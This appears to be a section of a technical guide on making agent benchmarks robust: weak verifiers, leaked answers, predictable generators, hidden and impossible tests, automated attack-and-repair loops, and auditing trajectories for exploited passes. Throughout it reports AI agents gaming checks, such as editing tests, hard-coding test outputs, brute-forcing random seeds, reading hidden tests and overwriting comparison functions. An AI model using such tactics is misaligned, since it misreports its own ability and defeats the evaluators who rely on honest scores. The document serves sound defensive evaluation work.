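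*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the kernel into the software that companies use to run language models, then measures how long a user would wait for the model's output. A kernel that returns before finishing its work can appear fast on a simple timer, but the user still has to wait for the result. The setup is more complicated, and because the measurement includes the rest of the software, it could hide a small improvement in one kernel.

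Finally, the agent should have only the permissions the task needs. AgentBench's database container ran with administrator rights and could control the container software on the host machine, although the task was only to answer questions about a database. Together with the flaw that ran answers as code, these permissions would have let an agent take over the host. Restricting permissions takes more work than using one generous default, because the builder has to consider each task separately. It can also make a benchmark less realistic, since installing software and changing system settings are ordinary parts of command-line work.

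These measures can also make a verifier reject honest work. Thaman's protections barely changed how often agents completed the tasks. But after Zhong and colleagues strengthened the verifiers for 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a statistical model, a new check compared the agent's calculations with a reference and rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the formula.

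On KernelBench, running each trial in its own process broke some valid kernels that called the graphics libraries directly. Another defence blocked the standard method of submitting a custom kernel, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt until the researchers relaxed it. The models making the repairs had tested them only against the reference solution, which still passed because it doesn't use that method. Before release, a builder should run the verifier on several honest solutions written in different ways.

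## Writing tasks and checks that only the intended skill can pass

An agent that can't access the answers or the scoring can still get credit for bad work if the verifier checks the wrong thing. It may pass with an empty reply, an incorrect fix or a program that works only on the test inputs. The fault lies in the task or the check, and agents often benefit from it without trying to.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two criteria. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. A task violates task validity if it has a shortcut or is impossible to solve. A check violates outcome validity if it is too loose or too strict.

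Zhu and colleagues turned these criteria into a list of questions for builders, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Some later builders have applied the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, reports that its main gap is the lack of a human baseline.

### Credit for doing nothing

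τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, the agent looks up bookings and changes them if the airline's rules allow it. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The check then requires an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat one built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

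An unchanged database is the right outcome for an impossible request, so the check is correct. But an agent can produce that outcome without knowing any ticket rules, which violates task validity. The overall score also becomes hard to interpret, because an agent that left the database unchanged on every impossible request and handled only a fifth of the others correctly would score about 50%.

The builder could require the agent to say which rule forbids the change. The builder could also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that always refuses gets no credit.

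Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues (2025) built FieldWorkArena to test whether agents can detect and document safety hazards and broken procedures in factories and shops. According to Firstsource's *Yesterday's eval tested a model. Today's eval tests a worker*, researchers at UC Berkeley found that a single empty response passed all 890 tasks. The validation function accepted the response without checking whether it was correct. This violates outcome validity, because a pass showed only that the agent had sent a message.

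### Credit for wrong work

CVE-Bench, which also gave GPT-4o credit for flooding a server, had a check that agents could pass without a working attack. In the type of attack it tested, the agent adds a yes-or-no question to a website's database query, with an instruction to pause if the answer is yes. A slow reply means yes. The check searched the database log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in the query, even where the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the score by 32.5 percentage points. A stronger check would put a random value in the database and ask the agent to report it.

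In another CVE-Bench attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that agents could contact the server without going through the website. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed that route. Builders should look into surprisingly good results as well as surprisingly bad ones.

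Checks that search the agent's reply for a phrase are weak because the agent can include that phrase among many others. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, an agent could pass by printing the entire database. Asking for one short answer in a fixed format prevents this, as long as the check rejects replies that list several answers.

An incorrect program can also pass because the test inputs are too similar. KernelBench varied the values in its test arrays but not their shapes or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published kernels under other conditions and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

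Tests written by a project's maintainers can be incomplete too. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incorrect patches could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *TestJack* (2026) describes a way to look for such passes. An auditing agent writes new tests and runs them on both the reference solution and an attempt that passed the original tests. If the reference passes a new test and the attempt fails it, someone has to decide whether the attempt is wrong or the new test demands something the task didn't ask for. *TestJack* applies this method to 4,487 passing attempts from five coding benchmarks.

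### Predictable task generators

Benchmark builders often generate tasks with a program, which gives them many tasks with known answers. An agent may then be able to learn how the generator works instead of solving the tasks.

The causal-discovery shortcut that Shao and colleagues constructed is a good example. When working out which variables cause which, the hard part is usually finding the direction. If two variables rise and fall together, either may cause the other. With ten variables, there are 45 pairs to consider.

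The generator put the data columns in causal order, so the order alone showed the direction of any causal link between two columns. The program only had to find which earlier columns help predict each later one, and this raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A reviewer who read only the submitted code might see nothing wrong, because the program opened no forbidden file and limiting the possible causes is a common modelling choice.

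Shuffling the columns tests for this shortcut. The builder puts the columns in a random order, relabels the answer key to match and runs the same program again. A method that relies on the measurements should score about the same, but one that relies on the column order should do much worse. In a random order, a cause comes before its effect only half the time, so such a method would rule out about half of the true links. The builder should repeat the test with several random orders, since one might happen to resemble the causal order.

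Shuffling should also be part of the released benchmark, but it removes only this one clue. If the generator tends to make effects more variable than their causes, a program could recover much of the order by sorting the columns by variance. Builders can look for such clues by writing programs that each use one suspected regularity and ignore the rest of the problem. If one of these programs scores well, the generator needs changing.

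In another of Shao and colleagues' probes, the agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The payoffs came from a random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same "seed". The agent's program tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round of data. With that seed, it could compute the payoffs and choose the best option every time, which raised the score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. To prevent this, the builder needs a secret seed with too many possible values to search, since shuffling the options wouldn't stop it.

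### Repairing a weak check

Builders can find many of these faults before release by running baseline agents, which are simple scripts that clearly lack the skill. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests research ability, scores an empty submission and a fabricated one for each task. The empty one should score near zero. The fabricated one looks complete but has false content, and it should score clearly below real agents' work. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) goes further and requires that a set of scripted cheats score 0 on every release.

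In a hypothetical task, the file customers.csv has 1,000 rows, and some customers appear several times. The agent must keep only the most recent row for each email address and save the file under the same name. The builder's first check is that the file opens and has the right columns.

The builder then tries out four scripts. The first does nothing, the second deletes every row, and the third keeps the oldest row for each address. The fourth does the task correctly but sorts the rows by name. The table shows what happens as the builder rewrites the check:

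| Check | Does nothing | Deletes every row | Keeps the oldest rows | Correct, sorted by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file opens and has the right columns | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No address appears twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every original address appears exactly once | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The file is identical to the reference file | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The rows match the reference rows, in any order | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

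The do-nothing script reveals a flaw only in the first check. The builder needs to run a plausible wrong solution to find that the third check ignores dates, and a correct but unusual solution to find that the fourth is too strict.

A script can still pass the last check without looking at the dates if the original file lists each customer's newest row first, because it can always keep the first row. The builder should therefore shuffle the rows. The instructions also don't say which row to keep when two share a customer's latest date, so the builder has to make the check accept either row or remove the tie.

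### Checks that fail correct work

A builder who only tries to catch bad work tends to make the checks too strict. Running the baseline scripts won't expose this, because they are supposed to fail, and a check that rejects everything will reject them too.

Checks can also become too strict after release. Some of OSWorld's tasks use live websites, and the scripts that check them look for particular elements on the page. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined the Chrome section, changes to the sites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks. This lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. Saving a copy of each website would keep the checks working, but the tasks would become less realistic as the real sites changed.

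Unstated requirements are another common cause. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many tests that enforced them. The ARE-bench procedure addresses this by having the task's author check every item that a trial agent failed. The task goes ahead only if each of those items was a fair requirement that the agent really missed. If the agent passes everything, the builder reviews the marking criteria but may not lower the score by adding requirements that nobody could infer from the task.

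### Hidden tests beside visible ones

Good checks make unearned passes rarer, but they don't show how much an agent fits its work to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests, and a reference solution passes both sets. The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. The hidden tests combine those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

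The measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it was over 25,000.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" only looked up these results, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run discarded it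 because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores the "reward hacking gap", but most of it wasn't reward hacking. One database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Its features worked separately, but they didn't share the information they needed to work together. The researchers say this was not deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. An honest programmer who tested features only one at a time could produce the same gap.

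Showing the agent more demanding tests didn't reliably help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points.

If a benchmark calculates its score from tests the agent can see, a second, hidden set can show how far that score overstates the quality of the work. SWE-bench already scores agents only on hidden tests, so it doesn't have this kind of inflation. A small gap between the visible and hidden scores doesn't rule out exploits, because an agent that copies a correct solution from the web will pass both sets. Hidden tests can also leak through feedback. Shao and colleagues describe a case from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which an agent used the error reported for each test case to work out the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions.

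### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that no honest solution can pass. It starts from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and uses a language model to alter their tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so a function that should return 4 has to return 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same function has to return both 4 and 5.

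For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on an empty patch, and kept a task only if both failed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 of each. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

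GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a function that counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second call, or an object that compared as equal to anything.

A pass shows that the agent's work contradicts the specification, but it doesn't always show that the agent meant to cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 followed an altered test for a database setting and said it did so for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A pass on the conflicting version is stronger evidence of intent, because no reasonable reading of the task lets a function return two different answers for the same input.

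These rates, such as GPT-5's 76%, can't be used to estimate how much exploits inflate scores on the original SWE-bench, because its tasks have honest solutions and its tests are hidden. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced the pass rate to nearly zero. Letting agents hand the task to a human also reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 9%.

Thaman and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more exploits on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench agents cheated more on tasks that had been easy in their original form. These results may be compatible. ImpossibleBench's tasks are all impossible, so an originally easy task offers no better chance of honest success, but its code may be easier to understand, which would make cheating easier.

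Builders can add impossible versions of their own tasks as a control and run them through the normal harness. Every pass deserves investigation. Zero passes is less informative, because an agent that fails 20 out of 20 independent impossible tasks could still have a true pass rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Environments that record exploits

A third approach is to plant shortcuts and record when agents use them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with 21 text games. It adds a small file system to each game containing something useful, such as the solution, a copy of the game's code with a bug, or the opponent's private instructions. All of the agent's actions go through software that flags the use of a planted shortcut, so nobody has to judge the trajectory afterwards.

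Twelve models played each game in five runs of three games. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Shortcut use depended heavily on the type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of the relevant runs, so a test with only solution files would have missed its shortcut use.

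In runs of ten Wordle games where the agent remembered earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Builders should therefore clear an agent's memory between tasks, or one discovered exploit could affect many results.

The study also reports how often each model won the games in which it didn't cheat. This rate can overstate the model's skill. Suppose a model can win 90% of easy games and 10% of hard ones without cheating, and plays equal numbers of each. If it cheats in every hard game, its win rate in the remaining games is 90%, although it would win only 50% of all games if cheating were impossible.

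The software reliably records what an agent does, but not why. It flags an agent for opening the solution file even if the agent was only curious and didn't use the answer. The instructions in the main comparison didn't forbid reading other files, so some agents may have thought it was allowed.

Efroni has since applied the method to Terminal-Bench, making it more relevant to ordinary command-line work. It still detects only the shortcuts the builder planted, and it assumes that the original environment has no others. The rate of shortcut use also depends on how easy the shortcuts are to find. In the text games, the researchers could tell the agent where the solution was, hide the solution among other folders or encrypt it. A model that uses 10% of planted shortcuts might therefore use a much larger or smaller share of the accidental ones in another benchmark.

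## Attacking and repairing the benchmark

Builders can close only the shortcuts they have thought of. They can look for the rest by attacking their own benchmark before release, trying to score as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. Language models can now do most of this work, which makes it practical to repeat the attack after each repair.

### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack, the auditing tool built by Wang and colleagues, directs a coding agent (here called the auditor) through three stages:

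1. **Map the scoring path.** The auditor finds the script that starts an evaluation, the code that scores it, the task files and any judging model. It notes every point where something under the tested agent's control reaches the verifier.
2. **Scan for flaws.** The auditor checks for eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary programs that search code for risky commands. It records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
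3. **Build an exploit.** The auditor writes a script that collects as much credit as it can, runs it and counts the tasks it passes. If the benchmark is expensive to run, a sample of tasks will do.

Wang and colleagues drew the eight classes from past incidents:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation between agent and verifier | A file added by the agent changes SWE-bench's test results |
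| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a network-management benchmark, has 5,000 answers in its public repository |
| Running the agent's output as code | AgentBench runs some database answers as Python |
| Prompt injection of a judging model | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt unmarked |
| Weak text matching | One reply listing 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" passes many WebArena tasks |
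| Gaps in the scoring logic | In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, a crash during scoring doesn't count as a failure |
| Trusting output the agent could have altered | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench's database container has administrator rights |

Anyone who runs a benchmark can get a perfect score by editing the results, so BenchJack's exploit has to work within a normal run. It must start the benchmark through the official script, use the default scaffold or a minimal one, and leave the benchmark's files unchanged before the run begins. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during the test. A fixed script can replace the model and send commands through the scaffold without attempting the tasks.

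These rules limit the audit to flaws that an agent could use. Zhong and colleagues point out in their own study of benchmark attacks that no verifier can stop a developer who controls the harness from slipping in the answers. One of BenchJack's WebArena exploits seems to stretch the rules, because the script that stands in for the agent's model also answers the calls meant for the judging model, which an ordinary agent couldn't do.

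Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks. Their exploits got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. Only on AgentBench was the score below 90%, because the exploit targeted database tasks and the benchmark also includes other kinds.

The scans also reported 219 flaws, most of which affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. This total is a poor guide to how much a score could be inflated, since one flaw in shared scoring code can matter more than dozens in separate tasks. Wang and colleagues also didn't show that each flaw the auditor flagged could be exploited to earn credit. They built ten working exploits, one for each benchmark.

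### What a near-perfect exploit score means

An exploit score shows how high a score an agent can get on a benchmark by exploiting it. Subtracting it from a published model's score would be a mistake, because the model may not have used exploits. Finding out requires examining records of the model's runs, as NIST did with its own past evaluations.

Luo and colleagues examined passing runs on two of the benchmarks that BenchJack attacked. On Terminal-Bench, they confirmed violations in 0% to 13% of the passed tasks they compared, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Pro, the share was 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs may have differed in their access to the web and to project history, so these figures can't show that newer models behave better. They do show that actual exploitation can be far below the near-100% that both benchmarks permit.

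On SWE-bench Pro, the models mostly copied fixes from the project's history, whereas BenchJack's exploit relied on poor isolation and on the harness accepting the test output without checking it. Repairing only the flaws behind BenchJack's exploit would have left those models' scores as inflated as before.

An exploit score can also be too low, because the auditor may have missed a better attack. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that an earlier attack by the BenchJack team scored 73% on OSWorld. The BenchJack paper, published a month later, reports a near-perfect score.

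### Attacking without the scoring code

BenchJack's auditor reads the scoring code, which an agent usually can't see during a test. Its exploits might therefore depend on flaws that no ordinary agent would discover.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the descriptions, but not the code, of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without solving the tasks. The agents passed 4,848 times, and a judging model classed 75% of those passes as exploits. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

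In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One exploit installed empty packages with the right names. Another started a dummy process that looked like the display program, and a third replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected three.

A later paper by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives higher figures. It counts 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) as exploitable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it counts 47 of 89 tasks, up from 13 in the earlier paper. Both papers report 3,632 exploiting attempts by the same three models, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers matched attempts to tasks. On either count, agents can exploit a substantial minority of tasks overall without seeing the code.

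Zeng and colleagues also measured what the code adds. They had three models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with and without it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Attacking model | Without the scoring code | With the scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often with the code than Opus 5 did without it. An auditor that can read the code is thus a rough substitute for a stronger agent that can't, which is useful to a builder who wants the benchmark to last for several generations of models. The objection is still partly right, because the researchers told all these agents to cheat, so even the figures without the code don't show how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

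### Looking for contradictions within a task

Attacking a benchmark reveals ways to pass without the skill being tested, but it won't reveal tasks that reject correct work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool for finding such tasks. It uses a language model to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment.

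They tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instructions named one data file, but the reference solution read another. A second task asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the scoring script checked for drug names. The benchmark's developers confirmed 12 faults, all of which human reviewers had missed in several rounds of review.

BIXBench, a biology benchmark, provided a more independent test because experts had already re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 separate issues. Five models together found 20 of these issues, and the best single model found 13. All five also noticed a fault the experts had missed, a reference solution that dropped two samples although the instructions didn't mention doing so. The check cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes, but a person still has to pick out the real faults from its 383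 findings, which include duplicates and minor points.

BenchGuard's main check only reads files. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an auditor that can also run code and inspect containers, and applies it to 168 benchmarks. It makes sense to read the files first, because this takes few resources and there is little point in defending a task against exploits if its reference answer is wrong.

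### Why one repair is rarely enough

After the BenchJack audits, a coding agent repaired the benchmarks and BenchJack attacked them again. Almost all the original exploits had stopped working, but new ones often succeeded. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable, and SWE-bench Verified needs a redesign rather than a patch.

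Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks whose first repairs had held up best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, exploits passed fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena and OSWorld. Because they chose these four for their first-round results, the final rates are better than a builder should expect from an average benchmark. A rate of zero means only that this particular auditor found no more exploits.

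Zhong and colleagues developed a similar method, the hacker-fixer loop, which adds a check that honest work still passes. In each round, a hacker model gets up to three attempts to pass a task without doing it. A fixer model changes the verifier to block any exploit that worked. A solver model then does the task properly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails or the rounds run out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs to common code.

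The relatively weak Gemini 3 Flash acted as hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out published exploits, their success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. On those same 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks that Gemini devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. The difference between the benchmarks is not surprising, because the KernelBench tasks in the study all use the same verifier, so one good repair protects all of them, while Terminal-Bench's tasks and their weaknesses are much more varied.

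Zeng and colleagues moved the scoring into a separate container, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. When Opus 5 had no access to the scoring code, its success rate at exploiting the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks fell from 69.9% to 30.1% after the separation and to 12.1% after the rounds. With access, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%, so a stronger future agent might still find plenty to exploit. The loop still clearly improves on leaving the verifiers unrepaired, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench have adopted an earlier version of it to audit their tasks.

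Repeated rounds exposed a series of exploits in one task, a bug repair in the astronomy library Astropy. At first the separate container still accepted test files from the agent. When the fixer stopped that, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the fixer dealt with each attack in turn.

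With access to the scoring code, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version but succeeded in all three on another version. For that other version, the fixer had collected exploits in advance and made a single repair. The repair left the borrowed comparison function in place, and only an attack on the repaired verifier exposed the problem.

### Closing one route, or closing off the information

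If the flaw is a leaked answer, a repair may block the path one agent took but leave the answer readable elsewhere. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish route closure, where repeating the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the answer, from channel closure, where no fresh attempt reaches it by any path. They call channel closure "empirical" because it holds only for the agents they tested and the number of attempts they made.

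Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through repair. In the first, from SWE-bench Pro, an agent had copied a fix from Ansible's history. They removed the fix from the history in the agent's container, after which the recorded command failed and new attempts solved the task honestly. Editing the configuration field that also contained the fix's identifier would have had no effect, because the harness never used that field.

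The second task came from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and required a description of an industrial robot's links and joints. Three models had each downloaded a published description from a different repository. Blocking any one address would have stopped only one of them, so Luo and colleagues cut off the network. None of nine new attempts then obtained a published description. Claude Fable 5 passed in one of them by working out the joints from the shapes of the robot's parts.

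In the third task, again from SWE-bench Pro, the first repair blocked access to the fix through the project's history. The recorded command then failed, so the repair looked complete. But the container still held a readable copy of the hidden test, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted the copy, two models made further attempts, of which one passed honestly and none reached the test.

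These are only three tasks, but the third shows that replaying an old exploit can't prove that a leak is closed. A few fresh attempts can miss a leak too. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, four independent attempts will all miss it 54% of the time. A builder would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the leak used. Searching the finished container for the answer takes less work and should come first, although it won't find an answer stored in an unexpected form.

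### Checking that honest solutions still pass

After five rounds of the KernelBench loop, the verifier stopped every attack that Gemini 3.1 Pro had devised, but it also rejected every honest kernel. When the researchers relaxed the checks that had rejected the honest kernels, 61% of the same attacks succeeded again, so the apparent security had come largely from checks that blocked everything. From the eighth round on, the relaxed verifier stopped all the attacks and accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels.

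A solver model would probably have caught this, but on KernelBench the researchers had saved money by using only the reference solution.

Zeng and colleagues set stricter conditions for accepting a repair. A reviewing model has to approve it, every saved honest solution has to pass, and a new agent that hasn't seen the verifier or the reference solution has to solve the task. In one task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the new agent's correct solution failed because it needed a file that the repair no longer copied to the scoring container. The fixer restored the file and kept the new protection.

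They also ran the loop without these conditions. Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Its success rate on attacks with the scoring code also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%, so a builder who looked only at the attacks would have picked the worse verifier.

Fewer honest attempts may pass after a repair because the repair is too strict or because the task is harder without its shortcut, as the robot task was. If none pass, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet validated for reuse. The builder can then ask a stronger agent or a human expert to try the task, and remove it if they also fail.

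Builders should run the same checks after every change, including changes that seem safe. In round 11 of the KernelBench loop, the fixer corrected a fault that had made its verifier reject the usual way of submitting a kernel, and the share of Gemini's honest kernels that passed rose from 0% to 94%. Over the next two rounds, the fixer added defences from other tasks, which brought the fault back, and the share fell back to 0%.

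A builder can guard against this by saving every exploit and honest solution and rerunning them all whenever the tasks, scoring code or container changes. Making new attacks and honest attempts takes more work, but it is worth doing before each release and whenever a much stronger model appears.

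## Reading trajectories to find exploited passes

Repairing a benchmark doesn't correct the scores agents have already earned on it. An evaluator has to read the trajectories to find out which of the earlier passes came from exploits.

Test designers treat the process behind an answer as evidence in its own right. Messick includes it among the aspects of validity, which means that if a test is supposed to measure reasoning, there should be some sign that the people who pass it reasoned. Researchers who study school tests look for this by asking pupils to think aloud or by timing their answers. A pupil who answers a question about a long passage in two seconds probably hasn't read it.

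This evidence is easier to collect from agents, because the harness can record every command. Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch for kernS, and both score 1. Their trajectories show that one agent reproduced the crash and traced the variable back to where it should have been assigned, while the other copied the function from a newer version of SymPy. Only the first trajectory is evidence that the agent can diagnose a bug.

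*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting only passes and failures hides three problems. Shortcuts and faulty tasks can distort the score, an agent with a good score may be of little use in practice, and an agent may do something dangerous on the way to a pass. Logs can also reveal evaluators' own mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had already finished testing an agent from τ-bench's official code when log analysis showed that the agent's prompt included actual tasks from the benchmark.

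### The steps of an audit

If the aim is to correct a score, only the passes need auditing, since a failed attempt adds nothing to it. A thorough audit has six steps:

1. **Keep full records.** The harness should save every command with its output, every web request, the submitted files, the verifier's output, the instructions and the network settings. If a log gives only the names of changed files, the auditor has to guess what the agent wrote in them.
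2. **Flag suspicious events by rule.** A simple program searches for events such as "git log --all", a visit to SymPy's GitHub page or an attempt to open the hidden tests. It should flag too much rather than too little, since a flag only tells the judge where to look.
3. **Have a model judge every pass.** The judge needs the task's rules as well as the trajectory, because one benchmark may allow a web search that another forbids. It should also read passes with no flags.
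4. **Have a second judge argue the other side.** If the first judge accepts a pass, the second looks for an exploit. If the first reports an exploit, the second looks for an innocent explanation.
5. **Connect the shortcut to the credit.** The auditor compares what the agent found with what it submitted. An agent that opened the newer SymPy only after finishing its own repair gained nothing from it.
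6. **Check a sample by hand.** The sample should include passes that the judges accepted, or nobody will learn how many exploits they missed.

### Two judges with opposite jobs

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passes from five benchmarks in roughly this way. Their program flags where an agent reads a project's history, connects to outside sites or uses files that the grader depends on. If the agent displayed a later commit, the program also measures how closely the submission resembles it. In one SWE-bench Pro run, GPT-5.6 displayed the commit that had added the Ansible module it was supposed to write. The variable and function names in its patch overlapped with the commit's by 78%, but the text was only 45% similar, so a search for exact copies would have missed this case.

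The first judge reads the trajectory together with the flags, the verifier's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation, with legitimate as the default. If the first judge accepts the pass, a second judge tries to establish a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge rejects the pass, a different second judge sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and checks whether the evidence supports them. This check is less independent, because reading the accusation may sway the second judge. When the two judges disagree, another model decides. This changed 7.9% of cases.

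An agent can fix the bug and still have its pass labeled "unearned", because the label also covers attempts to game the grader that had no effect on the result, and patches that change many files unrelated to the task. Anyone subtracting inflated passes from a score should therefore check why each pass got the label.

### How 87% agreement can give a kappa of 0.25

The 39 passes that two of the researchers labelled by hand also served as a test of the judges. The two agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87.2%. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

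Both figures are correct. One researcher was consistently stricter than the other, and only one set of counts fits all the published figures:

| | Lenient researcher: unearned | Lenient researcher: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict researcher: unearned** | 33 | 5 |
| **Strict researcher: legitimate** | 0 | 1 |

The strict researcher called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the lenient one called 33 unearned. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would still agree most of the time:

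chance agreement = (38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 0.828

Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two researchers filled:

kappa = (0.872 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.25

Because the sample is so lopsided, kappa depends heavily on individual cases. If both researchers had called the one pass they agreed was legitimate unearned instead, they would still have agreed on 34 cases, but kappa would have been zero. Luo and colleagues also report a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided samples, which is 0.74.

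The lopsided sample is a bigger problem for testing the judges. The researchers agreed on which of the three labels to give in 31 cases, and the judges matched them every time. But 30 of those passes were unearned, so the perfect match shows almost nothing about how often the judges accuse an honest agent. The match also leaves out the eight cases that the researchers found hard to agree on.

The sample doesn't resemble the full set of passes either. In the whole study, about 9% of the tasks that agents passed received one of the two unearned labels. Estimating how many exploits were missed in the other 91% would require reading a random sample of those passes. Even if a reader checked 100 and found no exploits, the true share of missed exploits could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

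### HackDetect

HackDetect, the auditing method of Shao and colleagues, gives the judge much less to read. A filter first picks out events, files or score records that might matter, and the judge considers them one at a time. The judge gets the task's rules, a list of the submitted files and a summary of the score, and can request specific lines from the saved records. It can't run commands or change the score.

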